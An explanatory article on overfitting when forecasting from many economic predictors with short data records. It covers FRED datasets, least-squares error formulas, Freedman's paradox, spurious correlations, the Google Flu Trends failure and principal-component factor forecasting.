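# Overfitting and Dimensionality Reduction When Forecasting with Many Predictors and Few Observations

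## What makes a forecasting problem wide and short?

Forecasting with many predictors is a problem in statistics and econometrics (the statistics of economic data) in which a forecaster has many measurements that might help predict an outcome, but only a short record from which to learn which ones do. An economist forecasting inflation can download more than a hundred monthly indicators of the US economy. Someone forecasting a presidential election can collect just as many, but has only a few dozen past elections to try them on. With such short records, a model may overfit, which means it fits noise in the sample, so its error on past data falls while its error on future data rises. Dimensionality reduction, which replaces many predictors with a few summaries of them, is one common defence.

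Economists began studying this problem systematically in the late 1990s. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) explains that "Big Data" in macroeconomics means a setting where the model is complex relative to the number of observations. The dataset itself can be small. The standard monthly dataset for the United States holds only about 100,000 numbers.

### One row per date

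The usual way to set up the problem is a table. Each row is a date, each column is a predictor, and one further column holds the target, meaning the quantity to forecast. T is the number of rows and N the number of predictors. The forecast horizon, h, is how many periods ahead the target lies, so row t pairs the predictors at date t with the outcome at date t + h. Here is the layout for monthly US data through March 2026, with inflation three months ahead as the target (h = 3):

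| Row | Month | Industrial production | Unemployment rate | 124 other series | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 1959 | value | value | values | inflation, April 1959 |
| 2 | February 1959 | value | value | values | inflation, May 1959 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 804 | December 2025 | value | value | values | inflation, March 2026 |
| 805 | January 2026 | value | value | values | still unknown |
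| 807 | March 2026 | value | value | values | still unknown |

Only the first T − h rows are complete, so the forecaster learns from 804 of them and then applies the result to row 807. The simplest model is linear:

y(t+h) = β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + … + ε(t+h)

There is one term for each of the N predictors. Each β is a coefficient the forecaster has to estimate. The noise ε, which has variance σ², is the part of the outcome that no predictor in the table accounts for. A table is wide when N exceeds T, and short when T is small in absolute terms. The two often occur together.

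### How big the tables are

The monthly dataset in the example is FRED-MD, named after FRED, the public database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Before FRED-MD existed, researchers built their own panels. James Stock and Mark Watson, who pioneered forecasting from large sets of indicators, collected 76 series for a 1996 paper and later 215, of which they could use 149. Others worked with 120, 132 or 171. McCracken and Ng (2015), in *FRED-MD*, complained that two researchers who started from the same raw data could end up analysing different data, and they launched a common file of 134 monthly series beginning in January 1959. The number of series changes slightly as the bank retires some and adds others, and it is now usually about 127. The April 2026 file had 126 series and 807 rows, according to macroforecast's *FRED-MD*, the documentation of a forecasting software package.

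Those 126 columns hold far fewer than 126 separate pieces of information. The labor market accounts for 31 of them, prices for 20 and the stock market for four. The consumer price index appears in full and in separate versions that exclude food, shelter or medical care.

FRED-MD does not include gross domestic product (GDP) because statisticians measure it quarterly. McCracken and Ng (2021), in *FRED-QD*, introduced a quarterly companion with 248 series, most of which start in the first quarter of 1959. According to macroforecast's *FRED-QD*, the April 2026 version has 245 series and 269 rows, so the quarterly table has nearly as many columns as rows even before a forecaster adds more columns.

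Forecasters can rarely train on all 269 quarters. Some series start late (manufacturing output goes back only to 1987, or 156 quarters), and testing a model requires holding back some quarters. *From Many Models, One* (2025), which compares forecasting models on US data, starts with an estimation sample of 72 quarters, from 1990 to 2007. This kind of work typically has roughly 60 to 250 usable quarters, but other datasets can be shorter. *fev-bench* (2025), a collection of forecasting tasks for comparing models, includes an Australian tourism dataset with 36 quarters per series.

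Elections are the extreme case. Japan had held 28 lower-house elections under postwar universal suffrage by mid-2024, which *Forecasting Japanese elections* (2026) identifies as an acute difficulty for any model with many parameters. The United States has held 20 presidential elections since 1948. It is tempting to count states instead, since each election then yields 51 results (with the District of Columbia). Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, show why this gains so little. They consider the share of states that a forecaster calls correctly. If the calls in any two states have correlation ρ within an election, and s² is the variance of a single call, then over M states and T elections the variance of that share is

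s²(1 − ρ)/(M × T) + s²ρ/T

Adding states shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. For example, 51 states would be equivalent to about two independent ones if ρ were 0.5, an illustrative value.

### Why columns are cheap and rows are not

Forecasters can add a predictor by downloading another series, but they must wait a month, a quarter, or four years for another observation, and they cannot run past periods again to get more. The FRED-MD file has unemployment rates for only 806 of its 807 months because the federal shutdown of October 2025 stopped that month's household survey, and nobody can recover the missing answers. Observations can also overlap. If the target is inflation over the coming twelve months, neighbouring rows share eleven of those months, so 807 rows contain only 67 separate years.

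Forecasters can keep adding columns by including lags, meaning earlier values of the same series, since last month's unemployment rate may matter as well as this month's. Using twelve monthly values of each FRED-MD series gives 1,512 columns and 807 rows. For FRED-QD, the current quarter and the one before it are enough to give 490 columns and 269 rows. Lags can therefore make a dataset wide even when it has more rows than series. This is why Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026), in *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, can write that macroeconomic forecasters routinely face many more candidate predictors than observations, even though they put typical panels at 100 to 200 series and 200 to 700 dates.

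Transformations add more predictors. A price index can enter the table as a level, a growth rate or the change in the growth rate, and the FRED files suggest a code for each series. The suggested code is not always the best one. When McCracken and Ng instead chose codes by statistical tests of whether a series tends to return to a stable level, their forecasts of price series typically improved, but their forecasts of real and financial series more often got worse. A forecaster who isn't sure may include several versions of a series and use the model to determine which are useful. Products of predictors can also be added, since high unemployment, for example, may matter more when interest rates are also high. With 126 series, there are 7,875 distinct pairs.

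Election forecasters face the same imbalance. Grimmer and his co-authors remark that even thousands or millions of measured voter attributes would not solve the problem, because there would still be too few elections to learn how those attributes relate to votes.

Old rows may also come from an economy that worked differently. Rossi's (2021) survey, *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, lists the familiar breaks: the sharp fall in the volatility of many economic series in the mid-1980s, the recession of 2007–09, and COVID-19. Relationships between variables also changed. Oil prices helped predict stock prices in the 1970s but later stopped doing so. The Federal Reserve and professional forecasters underpredicted US inflation through the 1970s, then overpredicted it for two decades after 1980. A column's meaning can change too. FRED-MD's help-wanted index began as a measure of newspaper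 advertising, which tracked the job market well until employers moved their advertisements online.

So should a forecaster throw the old rows away? Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, works out what is at stake when relationships drift smoothly and the forecaster uses only the latest R rows. The error in the estimated coefficients is then of the order of

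1/√R + R/T

The first term is noise, which falls as the window gets longer, and the second is staleness, which rises. The number of rows that help can therefore be well below the number in the file. Testing for a break does not settle how many rows to use. Rossi shows that a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change.

### Measuring a forecast

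In-sample error is a model's error on the data the forecaster used to fit it. Out-of-sample error is its error on later data. Out-of-sample error matters for forecasting, and a low in-sample error does not guarantee that it will be low. *A primer on data-driven modeling of complex social systems* (2022) illustrates this with US elections, where extra parameters bring a model closer to past results without necessarily improving its predictions of future ones.

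The usual yardstick is the mean squared forecast error, or MSFE. If a forecaster makes P forecasts, and ŷ is the forecast of y,

MSFE = (1/P) × the sum of (y − ŷ)² over the P forecasts

Squaring the errors makes one miss of four percentage points count as much as sixteen misses of one point, so a single deep recession can dominate the average for a whole decade.

An MSFE is hard to interpret on its own because some variables are harder to forecast than others. Researchers therefore divide it by the MSFE of a benchmark, a simple forecast that a good method should beat. A model with an MSFE of 3.8 against a benchmark's 4.0 has a ratio of 0.95, so its MSFE is 5% lower. Finance papers often report one minus this ratio, called the out-of-sample R², which is 0.05 here.

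Two benchmarks are standard. The historical average forecasts that the next value will equal the mean of all values so far. It is the usual opponent for stock returns, and a harder one than it looks: Rossi cites work by Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch, who found that most models with a good past record, especially through the oil shocks of the early 1970s, had come to forecast poorly relative to the historical mean. The second benchmark, the AR(1), uses only the target's own last value:

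ŷ(t+h) = a + b × y(t)

It suits series that change slowly, such as the unemployment rate, where today's value already contains most of the available information about next month's.

Why simple forecasts are hard to beat becomes clearer once the error is in pieces. Imagine that the same economy could produce many alternative histories of length T, and that a forecaster fitted the same method to each. The forecasts would differ from one history to the next, and their scatter around their own average is the variance. The gap between that average and the best possible forecast is the bias. Noise in the outcome itself comes on top, and no method can remove it. Averaged over the situations in which the forecaster might have to make a forecast,

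MSFE = bias² + variance + σ²

The historical average has almost no variance. If the outcome fluctuates independently around a fixed mean, the expected squared error is σ² × (1 + 1/T), which with 60 quarters of data is less than 2% above the minimum possible, σ². Its bias is the part of the outcome that the ignored predictors could have explained. By contrast, a regression on all the predictors, with N below T, has no bias if the linear model is right, so all its avoidable error is variance.

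Carriero and his co-authors add to this decomposition that a wrong coefficient does harm only if it changes the forecast, which matters a good deal when predictors resemble one another. Suppose two employment series rise and fall almost exactly together. A model that gives them coefficients of 3 and −2 will forecast nearly the same as one that gives them 0.5 each, as long as they keep moving together.

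A forecaster estimates out-of-sample MSFE by simulating the forecasts she would have made in the past. She picks a past date, fits the model on the rows whose outcomes were known by then, forecasts h periods ahead, and records the error. She then moves forward one period, refits the model with the new row included, and repeats the process to the end of the data. She can keep all the old rows (an expanding window) or drop the oldest row at each step (a rolling window). In *From Many Models, One*, the simulation covers 2008 to 2019 and yields 48 quarterly forecasts, which is itself a small sample. The simulation is realistic only if each forecast uses the data as they were available at the time. Agencies revise their figures for months or years, so *MACROCAST* (2026), a real-time forecasting exercise on FRED-MD, uses the vintage of each forecast date, meaning the file as it then stood.

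### Four responses

Forecasters have four broad ways of dealing with a table that has too many columns for its rows. They can compress the predictors into a few factors and forecast from those, as Stock and Watson did with 149 series. They can keep the predictors and penalize large coefficients, as ridge and lasso regression do. They can grow many decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no splits on the predictors, and average their forecasts. Or they can use far more parameters than observations and, among the infinitely many models that fit the past exactly, choose the one with the smallest coefficients.

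## Why does a model with many predictors fit the past and miss the future?

Forecasters need these four responses because ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, breaks down on wide data. Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors over the sample. As N approaches T, its in-sample error shrinks towards zero while its error on new data grows without limit. Both errors can be calculated exactly in a simple case.

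### Least squares with 60 observations

Take 15 years of quarterly data, so T = 60, and suppose conditions are ideal. The true relationship is linear, the noise is independent from one quarter to the next, and the predictors are independent draws each quarter from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Every series also has a mean of zero, which the forecaster knows, so the model needs no constant term. The average squared errors are then

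in-sample: σ² × (1 − N/T)

out-of-sample: σ² × (1 + N/(T − N − 1))

Here are the results for four values of N, in multiples of σ², the error of a forecaster who knew the true coefficients:

| Predictors (N) | In-sample error | Out-of-sample error | Share of the outcome's variance the predictors must truly explain to beat a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 8% |
| 30 | 0.50 | 2.03 | 51% |
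| 50 | 0.17 | 6.56 | 85% |
| 58 | 0.03 | 59 | 98% |

The noise in the 60 quarters consists of 60 random numbers whose squares add up to 60σ² on average. With one predictor, the coefficient that minimizes the squared errors is almost never the true one, because a slightly different value also matches some of the noise. On average, this removes σ² from the total. Each further predictor removes another σ², even if it is unrelated to the outcome. With N predictors, (T − N)σ² remains, and dividing by T gives the in-sample formula. This is also why statisticians estimate σ² by dividing the sum of squared errors by T − N, as Peng Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains.

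The noise that the coefficients matched does not recur, so out of sample the same adjustments become errors. If the predictors were exactly uncorrelated with one another in the sample, each coefficient would have an error variance of about σ²/T, and 30 of them would add 0.5σ² to the forecast error. The actual addition is 1.03σ², about twice as much, because predictors that are unrelated in truth always overlap somewhat in 60 rows. Ding gives the variance of a coefficient as

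σ² / (sum of squared movements in predictor j) × 1/(1 − Rⱼ²)

where Rⱼ² is the share of predictor j's movement that the other predictors reproduce. With 50 random predictors, the other 49 reproduce on average 49/60 of the movement in any one of them, which leaves 11 quarters' worth of independent movement from which to learn its coefficient. The average variance works out at σ²/9, a little more than σ²/11, because samples with less movement left over weigh more in the average. Fifty coefficients with a variance of σ²/9 add 5.56σ².

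Real economic predictors are far more correlated with one another than random numbers are, but this doesn't change the out-of-sample formula, which holds for Gaussian predictors with any pattern of correlation. Near-duplicate predictors make the individual coefficient estimates less precise, but the errors in those estimates offset one another in the forecast, as with the two employment series in the earlier example.

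The last column of the table compares least squares with a forecast fixed at the mean, whose error is σ² plus the part of the outcome's variance that the predictors could have explained. Least squares does better only if that part is more than N/(T − 1) of the outcome's variance. With 30 predictors, least squares does no better than the mean even if the predictors explain half of the variance of inflation, which few sets of economic predictors do.

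In-sample error reveals little of this. Going from 50 to 58 predictors lowers it by only 0.13σ², while the out-of-sample error rises ninefold. With 59 predictors, the expected out-of-sample error is infinite.

When N = T, the forecaster has 60 equations, one per quarter, and 60 coefficients, so the model can fit any target data exactly unless one predictor is an exact combination of others. Ding illustrates this by generating 200 points from a sine wave plus noise and fitting polynomials with more and more terms. In-sample error keeps falling and reaches zero at 200 terms, where the polynomial passes through every point, but error on a second set of 200 points is lowest with about five terms. When N exceeds T, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit exactly, and out-of-sample error depends on which set the forecaster picks.

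Useless predictors worsen forecasts even when N is well below T. Another of Ding's simulations has 200 observations and 40 predictors, of which only the first ten affect the outcome. As he adds the predictors one at a time, in-sample error keeps falling through the 40th, while error on fresh data falls until the tenth and then rises. By the formula above, the 30 useless predictors raise the expected out-of-sample error from 1.05σ² to 1.25σ².

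The gap between the two errors follows a known formula, so a forecaster can try to correct for it without waiting for new data. Generalized cross-validation (GCV) does this by dividing the in-sample error by (1 − N/T)². At T = 60, the corrected error is 2.0σ² for 30 predictors, close to the true 2.03σ². For 50 predictors it is 6.0σ², compared with a true 6.56σ², and for 58 it is 30σ², about half the true figure.

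A better-known correction does much worse here. Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, scores a model by

T × ln(in-sample error) + 2N

and the lowest score wins. Suppose that all the predictors are noise and that σ² = 1. A model with no predictors scores 0, and putting the average in-sample errors from the table into the formula gives about 18 for 30 predictors, −8 for 50 and −88 for 58. A forecaster who relied on AIC would therefore choose 58 useless predictors over none. Ding recommends AIC for most statistical practice, but he also notes that it may differ greatly from GCV when N is large relative to T. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, use a small-sample version, AICc, with an extra term that grows very large as N nears T.

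Even a good correction takes N to be the number of predictors in the model. N = 12 is wrong if the forecaster chose those 12 predictors after looking at 50 series.

### Freedman's paradox

In a 1983 note, the statistician David Freedman showed how misleading a good fit to past data can be. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers and treated the last column as the outcome. He regressed it on the other 50, kept only the predictors with p-values below 0.25, and ran the regression again on those predictors with the same 100 rows. The p-value is the probability that a predictor with no real effect would produce a coefficient at least as far from zero, relative to its uncertainty, as the one observed.

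Raftery (1995) repeated the experiment once and reported the results in a paper for sociologists. R² is the share of the outcome's in-sample variance that the regression accounts for.

| | All 50 predictors | The 21 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| p-value of the whole regression | 0.09 | 0.00001 |
| Coefficients with p below 0.25 | 21 | 20 |
| Coefficients with p below 0.05 | 7 | 14 |

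Six of the 21 surviving predictors had p-values below 0.01. Raftery ran standard diagnostic checks on the result, for problems such as outliers and nonlinearity, and found none. He remarks that many social researchers would feel confident presenting such findings.

His random numbers happened to give a better fit than most. Ding shows that the expected R² from pure noise is (p − 1)/(T − 1), where p counts the predictors and the constant term. In this design it is about 0.5. Over 1,000 repetitions, he finds R² values centred near 0.5 for the full regression and 0.37 after screening. The blogger Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, also ran 1,000 repetitions and got an average R² of 0.50 before screening and 0.31 after, while the average p-value of the whole regression fell from 0.50 to 0.011.

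Why does the regression on the survivors look so much more convincing, when its R² is lower? The p-value of a whole regression comes from the F-statistic, which divides the variation explained per predictor by the variation left over per spare observation. For all 50 predictors in Raftery's run, this is

(0.60/50) / (0.40/49) = 1.5

and for the 21 survivors it is

(0.50/21) / (0.50/78) = 3.7

Dropping 29 predictors lowered R² by only 0.10, because he had dropped the ones that happened to match the noise least. But the F-statistic now divides the fit among 21 predictors instead of 50, as if he had never tried the other 29. Its value of 3.7 would be strong evidence if he had chosen those 21 before seeing the data.

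The remaining coefficients also become more significant, for a related reason. In a regression on 50 random predictors with 100 rows, the other 49 explain about half of each predictor's variation, which doubles the variance of its coefficient. With 20 others, the variance rises by only a quarter. The estimated error variance σ² also falls, from 0.40/49 to 0.50/78 of the outcome's total variation. Together, these changes cut the standard errors of the remaining coefficients by about 30%, so coefficients that were borderline in the full regression now pass the 5% test.

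The result does not depend on Freedman's rule. Raftery also tried stepwise regression, which adds and removes predictors one at a time according to their significance. It left him with four noise variables, all significant at the 5% level and two at the 1% level. Bartels (1997), in *Specification Uncertainty and Model Averaging*, cites a much larger test by Adams, who applied 114 selection strategies to random data with 10 to 70 observations and 5 to 30 predictors. Every strategy that chose variables stepwise or by goodness of fit produced p-values below 0.01, although the true value was 0.50.

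*Honest Confidence Intervals for the Error Variance in Stepwise Regression* gives an example closer to what a forecaster might do. The candidate predictors were the returns on the S&P 500 and 50 columns of random numbers, with 48 observations of each. The fitted model included more than a dozen of the random columns with p-values below 0.03, and one had a coefficient nearly eight standard errors from zero.

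Screening distorts the coefficients as well as the p-values, and forecasts depend on the coefficients. Lukacs and colleagues generated data sets of 40 observations in which one predictor had a true coefficient of 0.05 and seven others had no effect. When stepwise selection kept the weak predictor, its estimated coefficient averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value, because selection kept it mainly in the samples where chance had exaggerated its effect. A forecaster who used that coefficient would overstate the effect of every change in the predictor by the same factor.

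They also ran a version with 40 rows and 20 predictors that were all noise. The 95% confidence intervals for the selected predictors contained the true value of zero about 42% of the time. A predictor could enter the model if its p-value was at most 0.15, the default in their software. With a stricter cutoff of 0.05, no interval would have contained zero, because only predictors whose intervals excluded it could enter. Lukacs and his co-authors argue that stepwise selection is only one instance of the problem, which arises whenever an analyst picks a single best model from a small sample and relies on it alone. They quote Freedman's conclusion that with many unrelated variables and no clear prior specification, standard methods lead to models "that appear to have a lot of explanatory power".

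### The best of many series

Screening is just as misleading when a forecaster looks at one predictor at a time. Suppose she has N candidate series, all noise, and picks the one that correlates most strongly with the target. Its correlation will be roughly

√(2 ln(N)/T)

Over 60 independent observations, the correlation between two unrelated series has a standard deviation of about 1/√60, or 0.13. The largest of N such correlations lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations from zero, which gives a correlation of 0.40 for N = 120, about the size of FRED-MD, and 0.48 for N = 1,000. This large-N approximation is about 10% too high here, and the actual averages are closer to 0.36 and 0.43. Even 0.36 would have a p-value of about 0.005 if the forecaster had chosen the series in advance.

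Because N is inside a logarithm, the first few candidates raise the figure most. Ten candidates already give 0.28, compared with 0.40 for 120. Economic series also overlap, so 120 of them amount to fewer independent tries, but this helps only modestly. If they were worth only 30, the figure would still be 0.34. More observations help a good deal more, but halving the 0.40 would take four times as many, or 60 years of quarterly data.

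Forecasters usually keep several series. A rough calculation shows what happens if she takes the best five of 120 noise series and puts them in one regression. The in-sample R² will be about a third, whereas five noise series chosen in advance would give 5/60, or 0.08. Out of sample, the five chosen in advance cost her about 9% in squared error, as the table above shows, and the five that won the screening cost about 25%. The extra error arises because these five had the largest accidental coefficients of the 120. (If she screens on the whole sample before splitting off some quarters for a test, she spoils the test as well.)

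### Slow-moving series

The argument so far assumes that each quarter brings new information, but many economic series are persistent, meaning that each value stays close to the one before it. The simplest example is an AR(1) series with coefficient φ, in which each value is φ times the previous value plus a new random shock. If φ is 0.9, a series that is high this quarter will probably still be high a year from now.

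Two persistent series can look related by accident far more easily than two series of independent draws. Each spends long stretches above or below its average, so there are only a few separate stretches in 60 quarters, and if the two series happen to be high in the same ones, the correlation is large. The British statistician M. S. Bartlett worked out the size of the effect in 1935. If two independent AR(1) series have coefficients φ₁ and φ₂, the variance of their sample correlation is approximately

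(1/T) × (1 + φ₁φ₂)/(1 − φ₁φ₂)

For independent observations it would be 1/T, so dividing T by the second factor gives the number of independent observations that would carry the same information about the correlation. At T = 60, with the same coefficient for both series:

| φ | Equivalent independent observations | Standard deviation of the accidental correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.13 |
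| 0.3 | 50 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 28 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 0.57 |

The formula is exact only for long samples, so the last two rows are rough. Still, with φ = 0.9, a typical accidental correlation between one pair of series is as large as the best of 120 was when the observations were independent. Screening 120 persistent series against a persistent target turns up much larger accidental correlations. With T = 6, the formula gives 1.26 for the best of 120. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so this result means only that some useless series will almost certainly follow the target closely.

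In *ARMAr-LASSO*, Tonini, Chiaromonte and Giovannelli (2024) prove a version of Bartlett's result and check it on 5,000 simulated pairs of series for each setting, with 50, 100 and 250 observations. The accidental correlations spread out as φ rises towards 0.95. In their earlier paper, *On the Impact of Serial Dependence on Penalized Regression Methods* (2022), they generated ten independent series of 100 observations and found that the largest correlation between any two also rose with φ. When predictors are more correlated, there is less separate movement from which to estimate each coefficient. In the 2024 simulations, higher correlation also led the lasso to select more irrelevant predictors.

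Both series have to be persistent for this to happen, because the formula contains the product φ₁φ₂. If the target has no persistence, the product is zero and a slow-moving predictor does no extra harm in this way. Monthly stock returns are close to that case. But a forecaster can create persistence by how she defines the target. Twelve-month inflation, measured every month, changes slowly even if monthly inflation does not, because consecutive values share eleven of their twelve months.

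The table for T = 60 is therefore too optimistic wherever both the predictors and the noise are persistent. Tonini and colleagues (2022) derive the approximate variance of the estimated slope when one AR(1) series is regressed on another, unrelated one. When both series have the same AR coefficient φ, this variance is larger than for independent data by the same factor, (1 + φ²)/(1 − φ²), which is 9.5 for φ = 0.9.

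As φ approaches 1, the factor grows without limit. At φ = 1 the series is a random walk, which has no stable average to return to. The correlation between two independent random walks does not shrink to zero as the number of observations grows. George Udny Yule described such cases in 1926 and called them nonsense correlations. His best-known example was the correlation of 0.95 between the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England and the death rate, which both fell between 1866 and 1911. To avoid this problem, forecasters usually work with growth rates or changes instead of levels, which is one purpose of the transformation codes in the FRED files.

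### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is a well-known example of a forecast built by screening. It used the volume of certain Google searches to estimate how many doctor visits in the United States were for influenza-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiles the official figures from surveillance reports and publishes them with a lag of typically two weeks. Search data are available immediately, so a good model would have given earlier warning. This account follows *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014).

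Google's engineers searched 50 million terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. They knew that some matches were accidental, because they reported removing terms that followed the flu data closely but had nothing to do with flu, such as searches about high school basketball. Lazer and his co-authors think this should have been a warning. Other terms that merely rise every winter had probably matched well too, and some of those would be harder to spot.

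With N = 50 million and T = 1,152, the screening formula gives a largest accidental correlation of only 0.18, so if the data points had been independent, even a search on this scale would have turned up nothing impressive. But they were far from independent, because they were weekly readings from several regions over a few years, and flu rises and falls once a winter in all the regions at about the same time. The data therefore contained little more than a handful of observations, one per season, for telling a flu term from a winter term, and there were millions of terms to try.

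Google Flu Trends completely missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which spread outside the usual flu season. "The Parable of Google Flu" describes the first version as "part flu detector, part winter detector". Overfitting explains this failure better than it explains the project's others. The engineers had chosen search terms that matched past flu data, and many terms matched equally well as long as flu spread in winter. The data gave the engineers no way to tell which terms would keep matching when it spread at other times of year.

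After Google updated the model in 2009, it failed in a different way, by overestimating flu. Google Flu Trends overshot the actual level of doctor visits by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season. In February 2013 *Nature* reported that it was predicting more than double the CDC's figure. Between August 2011 and September 2013 its estimate was too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

Overfitting would not normally produce a run of overestimates like that. Coefficients fitted to noise make forecasts erratic, but the errors should fall on both sides of the truth, at least over two years. A long run of errors in one direction suggests that the relationship between searches and flu had shifted. Lazer and colleagues reject as insufficient the common explanation that alarming news coverage had sent healthy people to Google. It might account for one season, but the overestimates lasted more than two years, and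 the model had not had similar trouble during earlier flu scares.

They suspect changes to Google's search engine. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms to users, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses for searches on symptoms such as fever and cough. A person who looked up a cough might now go on to look up flu, or flu treatments, without being any more likely to have it. The company's search blog listed 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. The model estimated flu from the relative volume of certain searches, and its users had no way to tell whether an increase came from illness or from a redesigned page.

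The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. The dates fit, and searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the model's errors. But Google never published the model's 45 terms, so outsiders could not check whether those searches were among them. The researchers relied instead on Google Correlate, a public tool for finding searches that match a given series. It worked only with national data, whereas the original model had used regional data. The researchers were also screening a great many search terms against a short series, so their matches deserve some of the same suspicion as the model's. The explanation is still more plausible than the alternatives, because Google did change what people typed into the search box.

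Whatever the cause, comparing the model with a simple benchmark would have exposed the problem early. A 2010 study had found that Google Flu Trends was not much more accurate than projecting the CDC's latest figures forward. Lazer and colleagues repeated the comparison for the later period, using the average absolute error in the estimated percentage of doctor visits. Google Flu Trends had an error of 0.486, while a model that used only past CDC figures and the time of year had an error of 0.311. Even three-week-old CDC data gave a better estimate of current flu than the searches.

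The searches still contained useful information. Combining Google's estimates with the lagged CDC figures and the Google model's previous errors reduced the average error to 0.232, about a quarter below the error from the lagged CDC figures alone. Part of this gain came from patterns in the Google model's errors. Last week's error helped to predict this week's, and the size and direction of the errors varied with the time of year, so a forecaster who recalibrated the model as each new CDC report arrived could have removed much of the overestimate. Google announced some changes to the model in October 2013, and a follow-up paper on the 2013–14 season was titled *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*.

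## What do principal components and ridge regression keep, and when do they mislead?

Google's engineers chose their search terms by comparing each one with the flu data. A forecaster who uses principal components shrinks her table without using the target at all. She first summarizes all the predictors in a few weighted sums, and only then relates those sums to the outcome. This makes sense if a few common movements, such as the business cycle, drive most of the series. Economists call such a movement a factor, and a series' sensitivity to it is its loading, ℓ. With r factors, series i follows

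xᵢ(t) = ℓᵢ₁f₁(t) + … + ℓᵢᵣfᵣ(t) + eᵢ(t)

where e is noise specific to that series. Nobody observes the factors, so the principal components serve as estimates of them. *The Dynamic, the Static, and the Weak* (2024) describes this model as still the most popular tool for analysing large collections of time series.

### The steps of a factor forecast

The standard recipe comes from Stock and Watson (2002), in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*. Their example is the growth of US industrial production over the next 12 months, which they forecast from 149 monthly series. The steps are:

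1. Make each series stationary, so that it fluctuates around a stable average, by taking growth rates or changes where necessary.
2. Standardize each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise the series with the largest units would dominate.
3. Extract r components. The first is the weighted sum of the series with the largest variance, when the squared weights add up to one. The second has the largest variance among sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
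4. Regress the target on the components, often together with its own recent values.
5. Apply the estimated coefficients to the latest month's components.

For the January 1970 forecast, Stock and Watson computed components from data through that month but could fit the regression only through January 1969, the last month for which growth over the next 12 months was known.

Software usually finds the weights from an N by N table of correlations between series. When N exceeds T, it is quicker to use a T by T table, which gives the same components. With 120 series and 60 quarters, the T by T table has a quarter as many entries. Its entry for two dates is the sum, over all the series, of the product of their standardized values on those dates, so it measures how alike the economy looked at the two times. The components are proportional to the table's leading eigenvectors, which are the patterns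 over time that account for most of the table. The number of components cannot exceed the smaller of N and T.

Stock and Watson made a forecast every month from January 1970 to December 1997. Their benchmark was an autoregression, which uses only past growth in industrial production.

| Forecast | MSFE relative to the autoregression |
|---|---|
| Autoregression plus inflation and interest rates | 0.97 |
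| Eleven established leading indicators | 0.86 |
| One component | 0.94 |
| Two components | 0.62 |
| Three components | 0.55 |
| Four components | 0.56 |
| Number of components chosen by a criterion | 0.58 |
| The same, plus past growth in industrial production | 0.69 |

These gains are large, but the 336 forecasts of 12-month growth cover only 28 separate years. Adding the target's own lags, as many forecasters routinely do, made the forecasts worse here. A companion study, Stock and Watson's *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (2002), applied the method to eight US series with 215 predictors, at horizons of 6, 12 and 24 months.

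### Why more series can help

In least squares, the forecaster has to estimate another coefficient from the target for each extra predictor. In a factor forecast, she estimates only r coefficients from the target, however many series she has. With three components and 60 quarters, estimating those coefficients adds about 5% to the squared error by the formula in the previous section, whether N is 20 or 500. Additional series help to measure the factors.

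Suppose there is one factor with a variance of 1, and every series has a loading of 0.5 and noise with a variance of 1. The factor then accounts for 0.25 of each series' variance of 1.25, so the squared correlation between any one series and the factor is 0.2. In an average over many series, the factor stays the same size while the separate noises largely cancel out. The squared correlation between the average and the factor is

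s/(s + 1)

where s is the sum of the squared loadings, which measures the strength of the factor. Twenty series give a strength of 5 and a squared correlation of 0.83. With 120 series, the strength is 30 and the squared correlation 0.97.

Stock and Watson prove that this works even though the forecaster has to estimate the loadings. As N and T both grow, at any relative rates, the forecast from the estimated factors approaches the one she would make if she knew the true factors. In their simulations with 100 dates and five factors, they score how close the two forecasts are, with 1 meaning identical. The score is 0.93 with 100 series, 0.96 with 250 and 0.98 with 500. Scores are lower in short samples. With 25 dates and 50 series, the score is 0.90 for two factors and 0.65 for five.

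The averaging also gives some protection against structural change, because drifts in the loadings of individual series largely cancel out if they are unrelated. Stock and Watson find that such drift reduces accuracy only moderately, unless it is combined with several other complications, such as persistent factors, correlated noise and many irrelevant series.

### Weak factors

In the example all the loadings were 0.5, but a factor can be much weaker than that. Take N = 120 and T = 60, with a noise variance of 1 in every series. For large tables, the squared correlation between the estimated factor and the true one is approximately

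s/(s + 1) × (1 − N/(T × s²))

if s is above √(N/T), and zero otherwise. The first part is the accuracy with known loadings, as before. The second part is the price of estimating 120 loadings from 60 dates.

| Strength (s) | Share of each series' variance, if all loadings are equal | Squared correlation with the true factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 8% | 0.89 |
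| 30 | 20% | 0.97 |

The threshold of 1.41 arises because pure noise also has a first component. In a table of 120 independent noise series with 60 dates, the average component has a sum of squares of 120, but the largest reaches about

(√120 + √60)² ≈ 350

because the weights can adapt to accidental overlaps between the series. A factor of strength 1.41 or less does not produce a component larger than that, so the first component has no more to do with the factor than with any other pattern. The factor is there in the data, but its component is lost among the noise.

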